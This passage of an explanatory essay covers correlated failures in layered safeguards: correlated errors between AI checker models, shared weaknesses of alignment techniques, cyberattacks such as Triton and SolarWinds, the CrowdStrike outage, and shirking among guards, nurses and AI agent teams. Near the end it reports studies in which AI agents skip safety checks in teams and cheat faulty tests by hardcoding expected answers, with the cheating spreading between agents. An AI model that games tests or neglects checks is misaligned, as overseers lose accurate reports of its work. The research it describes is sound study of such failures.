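The part before the plus sign is the rate for independent errors, and the rest is the increase due to correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept about 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to about 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 helps more, lowering it to about 4.2%.

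Most measurements used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The classifiers reduced false agreement from about 13% of false claims to 9%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Pairing models from different families changed the rate of false agreement only slightly, although developers often assume that a checker from another family will have different blind spots. With one type of classifier, such pairing reduced the correlation of the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by looking at who made the models.

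A second model still exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors by disagreeing with them, but it missed the other 60%. If the two models' errors had been independent, the second model would have missed the first's errors only as often as it missed any other false claim. Adding more models may not solve this problem. Kohli (2026), cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

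Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by asking models opposite questions, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models both answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of what pairs of models agreed on was false, and the method could prove between 2% and 11% false without an answer key. It misses the error if both models say that 61 is larger and not smaller, because those answers are wrong but consistent.

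### Comparing techniques for making AI safe

AI developers also combine different techniques for training models to behave well, and several describe this as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether these techniques would fail together.

They compared seven techniques:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training encourages the kind they prefer.
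- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating according to written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides who won.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alter them.
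- "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker models, then trains a stronger one to do what the group did.

Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail, and used published research and their own reasoning to judge which techniques each condition threatened. The first three techniques share a column in the table because their answers are almost the same.

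| Condition | Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
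| AI systems collude | Yes, except human feedback | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider bad behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three techniques in the first column have five weaknesses in common. All three fit into the way companies already train their models, which makes them the cheapest to adopt but also gives them the weaknesses of that process. A company that uses all three therefore has less protection than it would get from three techniques that fail independently.

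The only definite weakness that debate and representation engineering share is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI has few weaknesses in the comparison, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies would have little reason to build it.

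Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They relied on judgement and ran no experiments, so other experts might fill in the table differently. The paper is also inconsistent about whether deception threatens iterated amplification. Dung and Mai deliberately picked general problems that might affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely. However, they left out monitoring and safety tests, which work differently from training and might fail at different times. Some of the techniques are also alternatives that a developer might not be able to combine.

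A "yes" in the table means only that a technique has a real chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with the same weakness may still not fail together. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows the effect of a shared weakness if conditions take the place of inputs. Suppose a dangerous condition arises with a probability of 10%, and each of two techniques then fails half the time. Either technique alone fails with a probability of 5%. Multiplying those figures gives a 0.25% chance that both fail, but if the techniques fail independently once the condition arises, the true figure is 2.5%. The second technique still halves the risk, but a developer who relied on the multiplication would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of ten.

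## How one attack can defeat several safeguards

The ash cloud, the tsunami and the missing oil seals each disabled several units by accident. An attacker tries to do the same on purpose by looking for something the safeguards share, such as an administrator account, a network, a supplier or the channel that delivers software updates.

Failure rates are less useful against such an opponent. A pump that breaks once in 1,000 uses will do so whether or not anyone gains from it, so engineers can estimate the rate from old records. The chance of a successful attack depends on what the attackers want and what they have found out. Bunn notes that designers of security systems have to allow for people who may think of a plan the designers didn't, and for guards who grow complacent because attacks are so rare.

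Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. If a combination lock has three dials with 100 positions each, a thief who has to try whole combinations may need a million attempts. But if each dial clicks at the right position, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in at most 300 attempts. Multiplying the number of positions on each dial then overstates the lock's strength, because the thief no longer has to get all three right at once. Security designers therefore try to hide which safeguard stopped an intruder and to shut out anyone who keeps trying.

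### Three safeguards and one account

Suppose three safeguards protect a system, and each fails to stop one attack in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one attack in a million. But suppose one administrator account can switch off all three, and attackers gain control of it in one attack in 1,000. The chance that an attack will defeat all three is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because of that account.

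The table shows what a fourth safeguard, as good as the others, would add.

| Arrangement | Attacks per million that defeat every safeguard |
|---|---|
| Three safeguards, nothing shared | 1 |
| Three safeguards, one shared account | 1,001 |
| Four safeguards, all run from that account | 1,000 |
| The same four, but the new supplier opens a second way into everything | 1,999 |
| Four safeguards, the fourth run from its own account | 11 |

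When the fourth safeguard is run from the shared account, it stops about one more attack in a million. If its supplier also gives attackers a second way to disable everything, and this is as likely to work as the first, the total risk roughly doubles. Even a much less likely second way would outweigh the safeguard's benefit if it worked in more than about one attack in a million.

Giving the fourth safeguard a separate account cuts the risk about 90-fold, even if attackers can take over that account as easily as the first. This assumes that taking over one account doesn't make it easier to take over the other, which would be wrong if the same person used the same password for both.

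Three safeguards can still be safer than one when they share an account. One safeguard run from the account would fail in about 1.1% of attacks, while all three would fail in 0.1%, so the extra two make the system about 11 times safer instead of the calculated 10,000. But the account's one-in-1,000 figure may rise, because attackers have more reason to concentrate on an account that controls more safeguards.

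### The Triton attack

Large chemical plants usually have one set of controls that runs the process and another, called a safety instrumented system, that shuts the plant down if the process becomes dangerous. In 2017 attackers installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

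The safety controllers shared a network connection with the rest of the plant. The attackers entered the plant's ordinary computer network, moved into its industrial network, and from there reached the safety system. In August, bugs in the attackers' software caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the intrusion.

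The attack caused only an unplanned shutdown at the plant, but according to the FBI, the attackers had complete remote control of the safety system, which could have led to serious damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years and the safety system fails one time in 1,000, multiplying the two gives one accident in 10,000 years. That estimate would be meaningless if someone could reach both the plant's controls and its safety system, because they might cause the fault and disable the protection on the same day.

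Without a safety system, the plant would have had nothing to shut it down in an emergency, so Triton does not show that it would have been better off that way. The targeted controllers also exposed the attack, though only because the attackers had made mistakes. The FBI advises operators to put safety systems on isolated networks, with a one-way link if other programs need their data.

### One supplier, many customers

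Organisations with entirely separate networks may still buy software from the same company. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The White House later said that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The stolen data included government emails.

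The victims had their own staff and defences, but they all trusted the same update channel. Updating promptly is normally a good precaution, but here it exposed them, and customers who had put off installing the new versions escaped.

Attackers can also harm a supplier's customers just by disabling the supplier. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which served a large share of American health providers. Such an attack can cause nationwide disruption, however well each hospital protects its own computers.

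### When protective software is the common cause

Security software can easily become a common cause of failure, because an organisation may install the same program on nearly every computer it owns, give it deep access, and let its maker update it remotely. On July 19, 2024, millions of Windows computers crashed without any attack, because the security company CrowdStrike had sent them a faulty update for its Falcon program.

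CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The update contained new rules for detecting a certain type of attack. Such rules were defined to allow 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never tried to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the program tried to read an item that did not exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

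CrowdStrike had several safeguards against such errors, but they all missed this one. A separate program checked every new rule before release, but it compared the rule with the definition, which gave the number of items as 21. The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st item, as did the first rules that CrowdStrike released to customers. Those releases went smoothly, so they did not reveal the problem.

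A spare server would not have helped a hospital if the spare also ran Falcon. Repairs were slow because someone had to get to each computer in person. Tully and colleagues had been scanning hospitals' internet services from outside to detect ransomware attacks. They found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they had data on. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

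The scans could not show whether any patient was harmed or whether staff had found a workaround. Some of the disruption may have had other causes, but probably not much, because one type of connection to patient records failed 128 times on July 19, compared with about six times a day in the previous two weeks.

Falcon did many customers more harm than good that day. Whether it has done more harm than good overall depends on how many attacks it has stopped, which is much harder to count than crashes. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small group of computers first and lets customers choose when to receive them, but it did not conclude that customers needed less protection.

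### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages led people on social media to speculate about a common cause. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations given at the time.

| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
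| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system outage, with no further cause given |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patching |

The government and the five companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents. In a separate incident, attackers breached an unclassified system at the CIA.

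Of the outages in the table, only the NSA's had an official explanation that involved urgent security patches. The patches were for serious flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. On October 21 the NSA (2026) told organisations to patch their systems at once or take offline any they could not patch. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, even a website with no mistakes of its own was vulnerable.

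Four weeks later, the NSA's internal network for classified messages went down, in a disruption that lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching, although the NSA had described the work as routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP work caused some other limited outages. The flaw and its fix could each affect many organisations at once because those organisations all used PHP.

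#### The backup line at the FAA

The FAA's failure affected main and backup lines together, though it was caused by neither an attack nor a security patch. According to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician in Arkansas was installing a router on a flawed fibre-optic line. The router would not configure properly, and he forced the installation through. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that this set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with messages.

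Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic began reporting unreliable radar and communications, at times on both their primary and backup lines. The FAA halted most flights for more than four hours. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, an explanation that may be consistent with Bedford's account. There had been warnings, as there were before the L-1011 lost its oil. Technicians had tried and failed to install the same device in October, and another new router, in Texas, had also malfunctioned.

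If the cascade began on the backup line, the backup may have done harm that day. Bedford's account does not establish that it did, because even without the copper line the flood might have taken another route. The account does show that the two sets of lines were much less separate than controllers needed them to be.

#### How fast to patch

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad patch, but they leave some computers exposed to attack for longer. Suppose a newly published flaw gives attackers a 1% chance each day of breaking into an unpatched network, and one patch in 50 crashes every computer it reaches. An organisation that patches everything at once takes a 2% risk of crashing all its computers. If it patches a few and waits a day, it will probably notice any crash before patching the rest, but it accepts a 1% risk of a break-in. Waiting is worthwhile if a total outage would do more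 than half as much harm as a break-in.

The calculation works only for defects that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed computers almost as soon as they used it, so a trial on a few machines would have exposed it. Microsoft had begun installing its defective fix in the summer, so waiting a day would not have helped.

### Traitors among the guards

An attacker may also have help from inside. Sagan argues that extra guards can reduce security, in part because each new hire adds to the chance that one of them is a traitor. If one recruit in 1,000 works for the attackers, the chance of having at least one traitor is 0.5% in a force of five and 2% in a force of 20.

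Bunn replied that a larger force can also deal with a traitor better. It has enough people for a two-person rule, which never leaves anyone alone in a position to cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three people. A large force can also survive a betrayal in battle. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the fight becomes four against four, but if one of 20 guards does, it is 19 against four.

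The two-person rule can more than make up for a larger force's added chance of hiring a traitor. Suppose one traitor is enough to defeat the force of five, but the force of 20 follows the rule, so defeating it takes at least two. If one in 1,000 recruits is a traitor, the chance that the larger force includes two or more is about 0.02%, compared with a 0.5% chance that the smaller force includes at least one.

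That advantage depends on careful hiring. Bunn warned that pressure to recruit quickly can weaken background checks, and cited interviews with guards and other evidence that some American nuclear plants had such problems after September 11. If the share of traitors rises to one in 100, the chance that the 20 include at least two is 1.7%, which makes them less safe than the original five. The calculation also assumes that traitors arrive independently, but a group that can place one agent may be able to place two.

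Ghaffarzadegan's simulation has a fixed capacity for supervision, which leaves out another advantage of the two-person rule. The guards supervise each other, so supervision grows with the number of guards, provided that each guard actually watches the other.

### Layers against a skilled opponent

Whether many layers are better than one strong layer depends partly on the attacker. OscarD's *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) argues that an intelligent opponent can probe every layer and go through the weakest point of each. A capable enough attacker may pass any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs would not stop government hackers who knew of flaws that nobody else had found.

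The beta-factor model applies here if the attacker's skill is treated as the common cause. Suppose each layer stops 90% of ordinary attackers, but one attacker in ten can defeat every layer of that kind. One layer lets 19% of all attackers through, two let 10.9% through and three let 10.1% through, and adding more layers never brings the figure below 10%. A single layer that stopped 95% of attackers, skilled or not, would let fewer through than any number of these layers.

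OscarD adds that extra layers add complexity, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes mistakes in the overall design harder to spot. OscarD would rather show that a superhuman AI is safe with one strong argument that people could check step by step than with many weaker ones, but concedes that strong arguments of this kind are hard to find and may have hidden flaws. The shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai found among AI training techniques would matter even more if an opponent could look for them.

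But a layer can be useful even if it stops nobody. It may delay attackers, use up their resources or reveal their presence. Suppose a skilled intruder gets past five layers, each of which has a 20% chance of raising an alarm. If the alarms work independently, the chance that at least one sounds is 67%. This benefit can also disappear if the alarms depend on a shared component. For example, an intruder who controls the account that collects all the alarms may be able to silence them.

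Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent one may fail, and do not treat layers as a reason to accept weaker barriers. OscarD replied that budgets are limited, so designers must choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. The disagreement is mostly about money. A second strong layer is worth having if the defender can afford it and it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

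*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends defence in depth for advanced AI because no single defence is foolproof. It describes an accident in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process, and the accident defeated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. None of the other three would have been enough on its own. But nobody was trying to close the switch, so Goldsboro is better evidence that layers protect against accidents than that they protect against attackers.

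Defenders can learn more by staging attacks. American nuclear sites must be able to defeat an attack of a specified size and strength, and mock attackers with non-lethal weapons test whether they can. Bunn reports that these tests have been very good at finding weaknesses, although the guards know when they are being tested. The results also apply only to the specified attack, and guards who easily beat three attackers may be helpless against ten. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised its standard for power plants in 2003, the specified attack was reportedly still far smaller than the one on September 11, 2001.

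## Why people and AI agents check less when others also check

Unlike a standby pump, a guard may do less because a colleague is on duty too. Sagan called this diffusion of responsibility "social shirking". Mock attacks test how well guards fight, but reveal little about how carefully they watch a fence on an ordinary night. Bunn points out that such exercises probably hide shirking, because the guards know they are being tested.

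### Bystanders and lookouts

John Darley and Bibb Latané published the classic experiment in 1968. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The student then heard a recording in which one of them seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the voice fell silent, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person could hear and 31% of those who thought four others could.

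If five listeners each have a 31% chance of going for help, and decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. For two listeners at 62% each it is 86%, and for one listener it is 85%. On these figures, the number of listeners barely changed the victim's chance of getting help.

Groups of bystanders often do help in real confrontations. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present. Each person may still have been less likely to act than a lone witness would have been. A 2011 review of the laboratory work, led by Peter Fischer, found that the presence of others discouraged people less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. But most of what a safety checker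 looks for is easier to miss than a street fight.

Watching for faint signals resembles a checker's job. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, summarizes a 1989 experiment in which people looked for brief flashes on a computer screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Suppose a lone watcher misses 5% of flashes, and each member of a group misses 10%. If the three still miss flashes independently, all three miss the same flash 0.1% of the time. That is eight times the rate an engineer would calculate from the lone watcher's record, but a fiftieth of the lone watcher's rate. A group can therefore be much safer than one person even when its members make much less effort.

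### How many guards are too many

Sagan used a numerical example to show how shirking could make a guard force weaker as it grew. One guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so two guards are each 60% effective, three are each 45% effective, and so on. The force succeeds if any guard does. If each of n guards succeeds independently with probability e, the force succeeds with probability

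1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Two guards do better than one, at 84%. Three do slightly worse than two, five do worse than one, and when there are six, none of them does anything.

Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of what remains (a multiplier of 0.85) than by a fixed 15 points. Many sites employ large forces, which suggested to him that people experienced in guarding do not see effectiveness fall to zero with six guards. He also tried a multiplier of 0.95, and a curve on which guards at first become more effective as their numbers grow. The table gives the chance that the force stops an attack, calculated from his assumptions.

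| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 | Effectiveness grows at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

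Bunn based the last column on the idea that a guard who expects to lose will not fight. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A force large enough to win might stand its ground. Bunn therefore set a lone guard's effectiveness at only 10% and multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 1.2 for every guard added, up to ten. Beyond ten, each guard's effectiveness slowly declined.

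Under Bunn's milder version of shirking, adding guards can still do net harm, but it takes more of them. With a multiplier of 0.85, the force becomes worse than a single guard at 14 guards, compared with five in Sagan's example. With a multiplier of 0.95, that happens at 73. Whether a site with ten guards should hire an eleventh therefore depends on how shirking changes with the number of guards. Nobody had measured this relationship, and Bunn suspected that it would differ between countries and kinds of facility.

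The formula shows how much shirking a second guard can cause before the pair becomes worse than one guard. If a lone guard succeeds with probability e₁, the pair is worse when each member's probability of success falls below 1 − √(1 − e₁). For a guard who is 75% effective alone, that threshold is 50%, so both would have to lose more than a third of their effectiveness. In the seizure experiment, the break-even point for two listeners was 61%, just below the 62% that Darley and Latané observed.

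Ghaffarzadegan assumed a different curve when simulating a guard force. At a site that needs ten fully attentive guards, each guard works at full effectiveness in a force of ten, at 70% in a force of 12, at 60% in a force of 15, and at 55% in a force of 20 or more. Because 12 guards at 70% equal only 8.4 fully attentive ones, adding the first two guards weakens the force. But 15 guards equal nine attentive ones and 20 equal 11, so if managers keep hiring, the force returns to the required strength at about 18 guards.

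Shirking therefore made the simulated force inefficient but, unlike infiltrators, did not permanently reduce security. This differs from Sagan's result because the simulation assumes that effectiveness levels off at 55%. Ghaffarzadegan acknowledges that the pattern holds only if effectiveness levels off above zero. On Sagan's curve, effectiveness falls to zero, so hiring more guards would never restore security.

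### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. The second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors that remained after one check. Catching four in five of them would have lowered the rate to about 0.6. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

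*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar benefit, a 30% lower risk of a missed dose when staff double-checked the prescription. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double checking lowers error rates. Most comparisons in that review did not define an independent check or measure whether nurses did one.

That gap matters because a "double check" can mean very different things. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In what *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* calls a "primed" check, the second nurse knows the expected answer and only has to agree with it. The chart may show the same two signatures either way. The review also found that nurses often skip the check or do it incompletely because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads,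 have no second nurse available, or believe the check is unnecessary.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training simulation with eight planted errors and hazards, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Only 48% checked the dose together, and fewer than 30% did any of the other steps. They still identified or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards.

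Diffusion of responsibility is only one possible reason why the second check adds so little. A nurse may be unable to find a colleague to do it, and some errors are hard for anyone to spot. A confusing drug label can mislead two careful nurses, just as a difficult input caused separately written programs to fail. The hospital evidence suggests that double checking as staff perform it helps less than two independent checks would, but it does not show that patients would be safer with only one nurse checking.

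### Two people watching the same machine

In her own experiment, Skitka directly compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight. They had to keep the aircraft on target, report when it passed certain points on a map and respond when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

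In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to monitor. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid had failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If each student missed 31% of unannounced events independently of the other, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size, but not large enough to reliably detect a benefit half that size.

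The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a real co-pilot's other work, so some of them may have been busy rather than complacent. Both students could receive information from the same aid. The aid may have been a common cause, making each of them less watchful through automation bias, so that both could miss the same event without either relying on the other.

Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a companion study of professional pilots in 2001. Two-person crews made the same kinds of error, so a second trained pilot does not eliminate them. Because the study included no pilots flying alone, it cannot show whether a second pilot reduces these errors, or by how much.

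Skitka also found that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught how people come to rely too much on such aids followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also know that they have colleagues. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below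 $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs.

Teams generally built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. For a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

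The researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts to find out why teams scored lower than single agents. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but four points higher among runs that matched on those three behaviours.

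This fits diffusion of responsibility but does not prove it. The researchers did not control which agents ran tests or made repairs, so something else may have affected both those behaviours and the score. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

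The eight coders each wrote a different part of the program, so they were not backups for one another either. An agent that keeps to its own part may simply be following instructions. The closest thing to a backup was having agents review each other's work, but this did not reliably close the gap. That was true whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, and whether or not their instructions emphasized safety.

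Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work reliably either. Naming one of them as safety lead, with authority to change any file, did help. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, slightly more than the team had lost. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points.

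The safety lead alone made no difference with Opus 4.1, and on the recommender task it helped only some models. Combining the lead with the specification worked more reliably, though it closed only part of the recommender gap for Opus 4.6. These gains also had a drawback, because a program that catches more sepsis treats more patients and costs more. Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as the right balance, but a hospital might prefer a different one.

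### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also weaken each other's checks by setting a bad example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

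Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the tests was labelled as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Having teammates had almost no effect on cheating by itself, so diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain this well. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256. Cheating increased when agents saw a teammate's work and learned that the system had approved it. Even without teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code would count as accepted if it passed the tests, compared with four of 68 that had teammates but saw an empty record and weren't told this.

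Some agents copied a cheat even after it had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, and that they can still see the method after a rejection withdraws the permission.

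Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating thus spread as a cascading failure, so a company could not count those agents as 256 independent safeguards against it.

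How far cheating spread depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often this kind of cheating starts in ordinary use. But where an accepted cheat appeared, most models cheated far more often than they did alone, so the net effect was harmful.

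Honest teammates could reduce cheating by speaking up early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning in the team's chat, and two after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

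## Whether people take more risks when they feel protected

People may take more risks when they feel protected, as when drivers with better brakes go faster. This is called risk compensation, and it can undo the benefit of a safeguard even when the safeguard works perfectly. It differs from shirking, which weakens the safeguard itself.

Suppose a device would cut accidents per kilometre by 20% if nobody changed how they drove. If riskier driving then raises the rate by 10%, the new rate is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the old one, a fall of 12%. A 25% increase would cancel the benefit exactly, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, if a device cuts the accident rate by a share s, riskier driving cancels the benefit when it raises the rate by s/(1 − s). Riskier driving would therefore have to double the rate to cancel the benefit of a device that halves it.

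Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, expressed the same idea with a feedback number, f:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody reacts

The table applies his formula to the device above.

| Behaviour raises accidents by | Accidents change by | f | Name of the effect | What the device achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20% | 0 | No offset | The calculated benefit |
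| 10% | −12% | −0.4 | Partial offset | Less benefit than calculated |
| 25% | 0% | −1 | Full offset | No benefit |
| 40% | +12% | −1.6 | Overcompensation | Net harm |

People who take more risks because they feel protected can also shift risk onto others. Suppose that of every 100 people killed on the roads, 80 are in cars and 20 are pedestrians, and that seat belts would cut deaths in cars by 40% if people drove as before. If belted drivers instead crash 10% more often, deaths in cars fall to about 53 and total deaths fall by a quarter, but pedestrian deaths rise to 22.

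### Wilde's thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that full offset is the normal result. He set out his theory, risk homeostasis, in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011). It has four steps:

1. People have a target level of risk, which is the amount they will accept in return for benefits such as arriving sooner.
2. They compare this target with the risk they perceive at the moment.
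3. If the two differ, they change their behaviour to close the gap.
4. The accidents that result affect how much risk people perceive, and the cycle starts again.

Wilde compared this to a thermostat. A draught may cool a house for a while, but the heating makes up for it, and only a new setting changes the average temperature. He argued that better roads and brakes likewise cannot lower the accident rate for long, but that rewarding people for accident-free work or driving can, because it lowers the level of risk they accept. His prediction applies to accidents per hour on the road and per head of population. Accidents per kilometre may still fall if people use their safer cars to travel further and faster.

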